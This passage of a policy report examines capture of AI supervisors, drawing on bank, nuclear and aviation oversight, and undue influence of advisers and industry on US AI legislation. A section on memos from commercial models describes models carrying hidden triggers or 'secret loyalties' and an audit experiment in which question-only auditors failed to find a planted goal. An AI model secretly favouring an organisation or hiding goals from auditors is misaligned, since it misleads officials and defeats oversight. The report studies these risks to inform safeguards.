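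The same CVs also show a turnover problem among regulators that may concern an AI agency more. They stayed for shorter periods over time, especially the better-educated ones, and more regulators left when the private sector was booming, which is when a supervisor most needs experienced people.

Kwak adds that the revolving door can affect regulators who never leave for industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. An examiner with no wish to leave may still have to deal with a former colleague who now represents industry, and she will probably trust that colleague more than a stranger. A ban on taking industry jobs does little to prevent this.

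### Inspectors at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They can walk around the plant, read its logs and attend its meetings. Specialists from regional offices visit for more detailed inspections. The residents work for the NRC, which normally limits them to seven years at one plant.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had been going on for years and had left signs. Rust and acid had clogged air filters so badly that staff were changing them every day or two. In 2000 the company had photographed red, rusty deposits on the reactor.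 The NRC's inspector general later found that a resident inspector had received the company's report on the deposits but had not understood how serious they were.

The inspectors were in the right place, but they seem to have missed the problem mainly because they lacked the training to connect the filters with the lid. The company also misled them. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC and paid $28 million to settle the case.

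The leniency came from officials at headquarters, hundreds of miles from the reactor, so keeping supervisors at a distance does not guarantee that they will be strict. In 2001 the NRC asked plants of this type to check for cracks near the lid by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for the inspection, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision.

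The signs looked ordinary, which is worrying for AI oversight. An embedded official might see engineers repeatedly restarting a monitoring tool, as inspectors saw the filters, and dismiss it as a nuisance. She would be more likely to recognize it as a warning sign if specialists who had seen the same thing at another developer regularly read her notes.

### When company employees approve the product

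Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of a different arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. This long-standing practice saves the FAA from having to match every manufacturer's expertise, but these employees depend on the company for their salaries and promotions.

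The MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers assessing the plane did not know the full extent of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

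A US House committee's 2020 investigation found that at least four Boeing employees with delegated authority had known that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities counted about 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees, or one for every 33.

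An embedded official is in a better position than Boeing's delegated employees, because the government pays her and decides her next job. But a team that is too small could end up with Boeing's arrangement even if no one chose it. Eighteen officials at a frontier developer could not run every safety test, so they would review the results of tests that company engineers had run. Over time they might check only that the paperwork was complete. The in-house safety teams that developers promised the White House are even closer to Boeing's delegated employees, although no law gives them a regulator's authority.

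The history of MCAS suggests that officials, rather than companies, should decide whether a change is big enough to need a new review. A developer could give an approved internal model access to more computers and sincerely describe this as a minor update. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee whom a company assigns to certification work on the agency's behalf, and it set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. Both measures would also suit testers at AI developers, whoever supervises them.

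### Safeguards and what they cost

Wills, who proposed supervising AI developers the way banks are supervised, lists safeguards that financial and nuclear regulators already use. There is less evidence that these safeguards work than their popularity suggests.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving supervisors to another company every few years | Indirect: Agarwal and colleagues found that a different examiner often reached a different view of the same bank | Lost knowledge of the company |
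| A waiting period before joining a supervised company | Weak: Lucca and colleagues found little sign that banks reward leniency | Fewer recruits |
| Examining the same issue at several companies | Some, mostly from regulators' own accounts | Less depth at each company |
| Outside review | Reviewers found real problems in New York, at the OCC and at Davis-Besse, two of them after the damage | More people who know secrets |
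| An official who must argue the opposite case | Experiments on legal disputes, not on regulators | Time, and a risk that it becomes a ritual |

Rotation is the most popular safeguard against leniency. Wills would move supervisors at least once every five years. If a new official needs a year to learn how a developer works, a team of 18 with five-year postings would have three or four people still learning at any time. With two-year postings, half the team would be. The five-year limit therefore looks workable, and the agency could lose less experience at once by never moving a team's head and deputy in the same year.

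It is difficult to say how much knowledge is lost when a supervisor leaves. When the OCC closed an office, the banks it oversaw got new supervisors, as they would under rotation, and the effect on their capital lasted more than four years. But the new supervisors were also farther away, which may explain part of the effect. Gopalan and colleagues also found that banks with longer ties to the closed office reacted less, whereas they would be expected to react more if familiarity were the main thing lost. Long-serving supervisors may already have become lenient, so that losing them changed little. The economists did not test this explanation, but if it is right, rotation does less harm than its critics fear.

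Moving supervisors between companies creates a problem in AI that hardly arises in banking. There are only about five frontier developers, so an official who leaves one company's supervisory team would usually join the team at a direct rival, taking her knowledge of the first company's training methods with her. If she spent a year on CAISSI's central testing staff in between, some of that knowledge would go out of date.

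Having agencies take turns as examiners has a mixed record. Before the 1994 law, state and federal examiners both inspected many banks every year. Once the two took turns, supervision became more lenient overall, and banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination was due. Two agencies seem to work better when both can inspect at any time.

Waiting periods may address only a small problem. American law already bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank for a year after overseeing it, and Wills suggests several years. An AI researcher's knowledge can be out of date within a year, so a long ban might keep good people from ever taking the job. The government could pay officials while they wait. If five teams of 18 lost a fifth of their members each year, paying those who left for a year at the $300,000 salary assumed earlier would cost $5.4 million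 annually, on top of $27 million in salaries. That is expensive, but it might be better than failing to recruit.

Comparing companies seems the most promising safeguard against leniency in AI supervision. A supervisor who knows only one developer may accept its claim that nobody can monitor internal agents around the clock, but will find that harder to accept if another developer already does it. Hirtle and colleagues mention a former Federal Reserve governor's claim that the annual comparison of large banks' capital plans led those banks to improve their risk systems. He helped run the programme, so he is hardly neutral, but his account is plausible.

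Outside criticism has often failed when officials were free to ignore it. Kwak recalls that the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference in 2005 that new financial products were making the system less stable. Senior officials criticised him, and policy did not change. A reviewer of AI supervision would need the power to see the files and a right to a written answer. Kwak also suggests appointing devil's advocates inside agencies, and cites an experiment in which people in a legal dispute judged their own case more fairly after listing its weaknesses. Before approving a model, a supervisor could likewise write down the best reasons to delay it.

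### How far the results carry over to AI

Frontier AI has nearly all the conditions that Kwak thinks make cultural capture likely. The officials and the engineers went to the same universities and often worked at the same companies. The industry has high status and an inspiring purpose, and its technical questions often have no agreed answer. An official who can't settle a question on the evidence will be tempted to trust the person she respects most. It helps that many people in AI already worry about severe harm, unlike in banking before 2008. But an official from the field might identify with a developer's safety team and accept its assurances too readily, even while distrusting the company's executives.

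Closeness probably has benefits in AI oversight too. Local bank supervisors seem to help because they notice things that standard reports leave out, and such reports leave out even more about a frontier developer. But the size of the benefit measured in banking doesn't apply to AI, because it came from thousands of banks doing similar business, and nobody knows what the AI equivalent of a bad loan would be.

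The shortage of companies and measures also means no one could repeat these studies on AI supervisors. To show that state examiners were lenient, economists relied on two officials having scored the same bank on the same scale, and on some of the banks having later failed. The estimate of savings to the insurance fund used 116 failures and was still uncertain. Even with three serious AI incidents a year, it would take almost 39 years to collect that many. A team of supervisors at an AI company could therefore be lenient for a long time without anyone being able to prove it.

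A government could make leniency easier to see by deliberately doing what the 1994 law did by accident. Several times a year, a few testers from CAISSI could examine the same evidence as the embedded team, and each group would write down its judgement before learning the other's. Three testers for each of five developers would cost about $4.5 million a year. A difference between the judgements would not prove that the embedded team had become lenient, since the CAISSI testers might have missed something. But if the embedded team was more lenient every time, its managers would have a reason to investigate.

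That check would miss any leniency shared by CAISI officials and the officials inside the companies. State examiners went easy on banks because they cared about local jobs, and both groups of American officials would have a similar and equal interest in American developers staying ahead of China. The closest equivalent to a federal examiner would be a tester from another country, such as one from UK AISI, whose government has less to lose if an American model comes out late. UK AISI already tests some of these models before release, so it could give a second opinion on them without a new institution. It would be much harder to persuade developers and the US government to let it see internal models and incident records.

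## When expert advice to elected officials becomes undue influence

A supervisor who grows too fond of a developer may enforce the law badly, but an adviser in a senator's office can influence what the law says, and the senator may never learn how much of it came from the adviser. Legislators need advice, whether from permanent staff or from outsiders, so they also need a way to tell when it has become undue influence.

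### Facts, attention and values

Suppose a senator is deciding whether developers should need government approval before they release a model. An adviser who explains what the latest hacking tests measured is giving her facts. If he schedules so many briefings on biological weapons that she has no time to consider how chatbots affect children, he is choosing which problems get her attention. And if he believes that even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs large economic losses, but tells her only that the science requires approval, he is replacing her values with his own, because she doesn't learn that the decision depends on a tradeoff she might judge differently.

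This kind of influence is undue because it works without the knowledge or agreement of the official and the voters. An adviser who quietly steers a senator exerts undue influence even if the resulting law is good. This doesn't apply to a lobbyist who argues openly for his employer, even if he wins.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public. This definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what would help the public. The experts the researchers asked named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Examining how advice influenced officials, rather than whether the outcome harmed the public, avoids much of this disagreement.

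One practical test of an adviser's influence is to imagine that the senator he advises learns who pays him, what he hopes will happen and which serious option he left out. His influence was probably acceptable if she would still make the same decision, but not if she would feel misled. The same test applies to voters, who may not know that a company drafted their senator's bill even when she does.

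Attention is the hardest of the three to judge, because somebody has to choose what a busy legislator looks at. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Representative Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support the Great American AI Act. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a Senate bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was a large part of the motive.

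Neither case looks like undue influence, because Anthropic and Coxon spoke in public, where anyone could answer them. But both show that people at a company often determine when Congress starts to worry about a danger. Congress may never introduce a bill on a danger that no company announces and no employee resigns over.

### Why lobbyists mostly help their friends

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste of effort if lobbying meant buying votes or changing minds, as many people assume. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free help with a legislator's work. In this theory, the lobbyist provides policy information, political intelligence and labour, which help a sympathetic legislator do more of what she already wanted to do but would be of no use to an opponent.

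Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, which is worth something only if the legislator puts in effort too. Without help, a senator who cares equally about AI security and rural hospitals, and whose staff have 100 hours for the two, might give each 50. If a lobbying group then matches every staff hour on AI with an hour of its own research and drafting, her 50 hours produce 100 hours of work on AI but still only 50 on hospitals. She may well move more staff time to AI, where each hour now produces twice as much work. She could instead take the help and spend the hours she saves on hospitals, so the size of the shift depends on the senator.

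According to Matt Yglesias's summary in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig objects that legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and gradually spend their time on those that groups with money also support. He objects to this even though nobody has changed the legislators' opinions.

Lessig's objection is about attention, and the help legislators get on AI is very unequal. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Philanthropists can subsidise allies as well, and a foundation that pays for expertise on AI catastrophe makes that subject easier for a senator to pursue than, say, AI and wages. She can usually see who is helping her, but she may not see how her year's work would have differed if she'd had equally good help on every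 issue.

### How much a biased adviser can tell an official

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much an official can learn from an adviser whose aims differ from hers. In the simplest version, the best policy for the official is a number between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and only the adviser knows the right one. For AI, 0 might mean no restrictions on a model and 1 a complete ban. The official's loss is the square of her error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04. She knows that the adviser wants a policy 0.1 higher than the one best for her. He faces no penalty for lying, and she cannot check what he tells her.

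With no advice, she does best to choose 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

The adviser cannot credibly tell her the exact number. If she believed him, he would add 0.1 to it. If she corrected by subtracting 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on. But he can credibly tell her whether the number is below or above 0.3. She then chooses the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". Suppose the right number is 0.2. The adviser would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he tells the truth. If the right number is 0.4, he would like 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so he tells the truth again. The boundary is 0.3 because, when that is the right number, he would like 0.4, which is halfway between her two possible choices.

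The average squared error in a range of width w is w²/12, so her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. This is more than 60 percent lower than her loss without advice, even though the adviser is biased and chooses between only two words. The ranges are unequal because he is always tempted to say "above", so that word tells her less. Similarly, a senator learns little when a safety campaigner calls for strict rules, but she should pay attention when the same campaigner says a model is harmless. The reverse holds for a company's lobbyist.

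The economist Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that the official could do better still by letting the adviser decide. He would always choose a policy 0.1 too high, so her loss would be only 0.1², or 0.01. Letting him decide is worse for her than ignoring him only when his bias squared exceeds 1/12, which means a bias above about 0.29.

| Adviser's bias | What he can credibly convey | Official's loss if she listens and then decides | Her loss if she lets him decide |
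|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges the number is in | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.09 |

This is a respectable argument for trusting experts whose aims are close to one's own, but it leaves out most of what makes influence undue. For one thing, it assumes that the official knows the size of the adviser's bias. If she wrongly thinks he wants exactly what she wants, and he reports a number 0.1 too high, she follows it, and the result is nearly the same as if she had let him decide. Her loss of about 0.01 is smaller than the 0.031 she would lose if she knew about his bias and discounted what he told her. But a hidden bias of 0.4 would leave her worse off than having no adviser.

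The adviser in the model also answers a question that someone else has set. Real advisers often influence which question the official asks, and she cannot guard against this influence by reading the answer more carefully.

The calculation also leaves out consent. The loss is 0.01 whether an official knowingly hands a decision to an adviser or the adviser tricks her, but only the second is undue influence. The calculation also leaves out the voters, who chose the senator partly for how she weighs risk against cost. They may object to a decision by someone they never elected, even if it comes within 0.1 of the one they wanted.

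### What briefings did in experiments

Experiments with politicians suggest that information changes their positions, and that it matters who provides it. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment in the legislature of an unnamed southern US state. Working as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, Zelizer gave 76 legislators one-to-one briefings on randomly chosen bills about veterans. Legislators were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill if he had briefed them on it, an increase of about five percentage points from a low starting level.

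His results suggest that the briefings helped legislators act on their own values more than they replaced those values. Briefings had the largest effect on legislators whom he expected to favour the bill anyway, and support for one bill fell when he pointed out a drafting error in it. But the legislators heard little about the subject from anyone else. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and no committee was devoted to them. Far more people compete to inform a senator working on AI, so a single briefing probably matters less.

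Zelizer also found that advice spreads between legislators. When he briefed one legislator, the effect on a colleague who shared the same office was nearly 80 percent as large. The host of the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise* summarized this line of research as showing that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. An adviser to one respected senator can therefore influence others who have never met the adviser and do not know who pays him.

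*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists could do the same. In the most useful of its four experiments, an advocate for veterans and a non-partisan legislative staffer took the same information to different, randomly chosen legislators. The staffer's briefings raised support by about four percentage points, but the advocate's had no detectable effect, although he knew many of the legislators and met in person with nearly all those assigned to him.

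In the other three experiments, two professional lobbyists for colleges and universities sent legislators research and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. The research made no difference. Tweets are a poor measure of what lobbyists usually want, and Camp and colleagues point out that lobbying may work better while people are still drafting a bill. The comparison between the staffer and the advocate also involved only one of each, so personality could explain part of the result.

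If the difference is real, it fits Crawford and Sobel's model. Legislators discount what an advocate tells them because they know he wants something, but they trust a staffer because they assume he doesn't. That trust is deserved if the staffer is neutral, but it also makes a staff job far more valuable than a lobbying job to anyone with an agenda.

Mayors respond to research as well. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, and they changed their beliefs when they learned them. Telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This is better evidence than cosponsorship because it measures what governments did. But reminder letters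 are cheap and almost nobody opposes them, whereas rules for frontier AI are expensive and controversial, and evidence can resolve much less of the disagreement about them.

### What 17 experts saw in AI policy

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke with current and former congressional staff, academics, funders and people at think tanks, including a few in Europe and Britain. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops such models.

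| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Interviewees put agenda-setting first, ahead of anything resembling a bribe. They described companies telling legislators that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and offering their own voluntary safety policies as the natural starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. A senator can then win an argument about whether ten tests or twelve are enough without ever asking whether the company should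 be evaluating itself.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured AI policy. Their main fear was weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. These are informed impressions from a small, non-random sample, and they are nearly three years old. They show which channels of influence people noticed, but not whether those channels worked.

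The interviews also concerned only companies. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other interests can influence policy in other ways, but the counts cannot be used to compare the influence of foundations with that of industry. Wei was then a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that has itself been criticised for its role in shaping the Biden administration's AI policy. Readers would want to know this, just as they would if Google had funded the interviews, but it is no reason to dismiss the findings.

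The same former staffer said that adding technical experts to congressional offices can make "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. If so, a company might have good reason to pay for such experts without telling them what to think, although expertise is usually seen as a defence against industry.

### Fellows whom outsiders pay

Outside organisations pay some of the advisers who work in Congress. The best-known programme, run since 1973 by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, places scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies, usually for a year. Other scientific societies pay for most of those in Congress, and the agencies generally pay for their own. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 Politico article reporting that Google and Microsoft were also helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI and had come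 through AAAS.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose guide to federal AI policy appeared in earlier sections, focuses on AI and biotechnology. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described its fellowship programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, find an office that wants them and work there for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year, while recent graduates received $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay close to government levels because he wanted people who would stay in government afterwards.

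Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House.

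According to the Washington Examiner, the legal basis for these fellowships is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows certain non-profits to pay people who work in government. But the Act was mainly meant for exchanges with federal agencies, and the House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows. Anyone who thinks the fellowships are improper would probably have to persuade Congress to change those rules, because they are no secret and both parties use them.

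Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that interest their funder. Bordelon, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reports a separate fear that Open Philanthropy's network has drawn Congress's attention towards distant threats to human survival and away from present harms, including some that leading AI companies would rather keep off the agenda. He found fellows working in the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both of which matter for AI rules.

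Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for their views and lets the host office direct their work. Zwetsloot said Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policies. He also told the Chronicle that former employees of AI companies are sometimes among those companies' sharpest critics. AAAS calls its fellowships non-partisan, and its congressional fellows interview with offices that can turn them down.

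These replies mostly answer the charge that a donor gives orders. They do less to answer Bordelon's critics, because a donor who pays for 15 people with a background in AI and biological risk will make the offices better at thinking about those subjects without needing to give orders. Whether that is a distortion or a correction depends on how well informed the offices were about those risks before, and a legislature that mostly heard from industry lobbyists may have needed the help.

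There is little evidence that a fellow changed a policy. The best-known example concerns Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had a Horizon fellow in his office. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to certain foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe support limits on chip exports, but so do many senators who worry about China, including Banks. If the fellow did work on the bill, the episode looks like what Hall and Deardorff call a subsidy to a legislator who already agreed. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence act.

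Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, found that all the fellows who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. It also said it was too early to be confident about the programme's effect on their careers. These findings don't show whether the fellowships changed any laws, and the evidence available now can't settle the argument between the programme's supporters and critics. If more offices ask for a fellow than Horizon can supply, it could assign some by lottery and let researchers compare what the offices did, much as Zelizer compared bills.

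### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. In June, Anthropic had published a framework calling for binding rules. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted state AI laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company presented the October draft as a faithful version of the June framework.

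*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that crossed California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay the outside evaluators who checked them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

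Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. It would let evaluators certify themselves and bar Commerce from ever setting standards for them or for the models. States would lose their power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he found some improvements on FRONTIER, including good security requirements and ways of dealing with models that escape or automate AI research.

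One clause shows how a value judgement can pass for technical drafting. Before blocking a model, the court would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The clause would therefore favour release in every close case, though a busy staffer could read it as ordinary fairness to companies. A senator who copied it without noticing this would adopt Anthropic's view of how much risk is acceptable.

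The offices Anthropic approached knew who had written the text, so the company did not deceive them. Handing a legislator a finished bill is an unusually complete version of Hall and Deardorff's subsidy, and campaign groups do it too. Voters, however, learned of the draft only because somebody leaked it. By October 20 the company had told lawmakers that it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Critics with no access to the private meetings had found the problem within days of seeing the text.

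Companies can also influence a bill by opposing it. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl that the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill had been close to introduction before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If so, the senators presumably knew whose objection had stopped them. A company that can delay a bill backed by leaders of both parties has a great deal of power, and voters may reasonably dislike that, but it is a different problem from undue influence because everyone involved can see the power being used.

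### Memos from the companies' own models

A senator's staff may also get advice from a frontier developer by using its AI products. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial AI products as the public, according to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, who write for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Staff use them for background research, bill summaries and first drafts of memos. A staffer who asks ChatGPT for ways to regulate AI developers gets a list that omits some options and puts the rest in a particular order. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would be subject to those rules.

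A model could serve someone else's interests through a general political slant, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour under certain conditions, or a "secret loyalty" that leads it to favour one person or organisation whenever it can. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions, as a congressional office would have to, failed.

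Dillingham and colleagues worry most about loyalty to the president, because the executive branch both tests the models and awards contracts to the companies. They want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. They report no case of a developer biasing its model to influence legislation, and a company would take a serious risk by trying. But a model could become biased without anyone intending it, for example if it learned from a company's own account of its safety policies and came to treat those policies as the sensible middle ground.

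An office could check for crude bias with little effort. It could put the same question about a bill to models from three competing developers and compare which options each left out, or change the name of the company in the question and see whether the answer changed. Neither check would find a well-hidden loyalty, but either might catch the ordinary slant that matters most in daily work, unless all the developers share it.

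### One test for companies and philanthropists

People often judge whether influence is undue by whether they like its source. Someone who fears AI may see a company-funded fellow as a lobbyist and a foundation-funded one as a public servant, while someone who fears regulation may see the reverse. The dispute over evaluators' ties to effective altruism followed the same pattern. Asking who could see the adviser's preferences gives the same answer whichever side one is on.

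| Adviser | Whose preferences may enter | Can the official see them? | Can voters see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, warning about his former employer | His own | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, with its draft bill | The company's | Yes, though the effect of a clause may be hard to spot | Only after the leak |
| A fellow whom technology companies help to pay | The companies', or the fellow's own | The host can, but colleagues who take cues from the office may not | If they look it up |
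| A fellow whom Horizon pays | Its donors', or the fellow's own | The host can, but colleagues who take cues from the office may not | If they look it up |
| A commercial AI model | The developer's, or those of anyone who can put pressure on it | No | No |

Fellows funded by companies and fellows funded by philanthropists get the same result on the test. A company's financial interest is usually narrower and easier to predict than a philanthropist's convictions, so it may be easier to discount. A philanthropist gains no money if the senator agrees, but someone who believes that humanity's survival is at stake can have at least as strong a reason to leave out an inconvenient fact. Of the five models, the commercial one has attracted the least public complaint and does worst on the test.

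### Disclosure, recusal, public money and opposing advice

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Offices that introduce a bill could publish the names of outside groups that supplied text. Fellows could state in their memos who pays them, which would help colleagues in other offices who may now mistake those memos for neutral staff work. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and one expected disclosing lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly.

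Laboratory evidence supports some of that doubt. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Estimating the value of coins is very different from writing laws, and senators have more practice at discounting advice than most people. But Crawford and Sobel's arithmetic also suggests that revealing a small bias can make decisions less accurate. The main reason for disclosure is therefore consent. If a senator and her voters know about her adviser's interest, they can decide whether to accept it.

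Recusal means keeping advisers away from matters in which they have an interest. It works well for financial interests, because an office can easily bar visiting engineers from questions about their own companies, but it works badly for beliefs. A donor that cares about AI risk in general has an interest in nearly every AI bill, so a fellow it funds who stepped aside from all of them would have little AI legislation left to work on. A narrower rule could keep fellows away from grants or contracts for their funder and from bills that the funder is actively lobbying on.

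Congress has so far preferred free help, but public funding would remove the outside payer and would not cost much. Even if all 15 of Horizon's congressional placements had served at once, paying them an assumed $200,000 each, including benefits, would have cost $3 million a year, about 2 percent of what the Congressional Research Service spent in 2024. Zwetsloot himself says fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs these skills permanently. Public funding would let Congress, rather than donors, decide which subjects deserve experts, though it would not make advisers neutral, since an engineer brings the same convictions to the job whoever pays her.

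Opposing advisers seem the most promising protection against an adviser who leaves things out. Each has a reason to mention what the other would rather omit, so the senator need not know in advance what is missing. Zelizer argues that caucuses are trusted sources partly because their members come from both parties and disagree about much else. Anthropic's confidential draft had many such opponents, but only after it leaked. Before introducing a bill drafted by a company or campaign group, a senator could give a likely critic a week to review the text and point out effects the senator had not noticed.

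Advisers who disagree can also share a blind spot. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, complains that officials rely almost entirely on technologists. He counted only four people without a technical background among the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee. He also criticizes a federal task force on giving researchers access to computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, and their 104-page report had only two paragraphs establishing the problem. Mittelsteadt thinks an economist would have asked whether a shortage of computing power was keeping people out, and he doubts that it was. Many academics would say it was, but his complaint that the report hardly addressed the question is fair.

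A senator deciding on AI approval might hear from a developer, a safety campaigner, and someone who knows how licensing has worked for medicines or aircraft. Opposing advice costs money, and industry employs most of the lobbyists, so unpaid critics will often go unheard. Publicly funded staff could help fill this gap by preparing the best case against whatever the office has heard most often.
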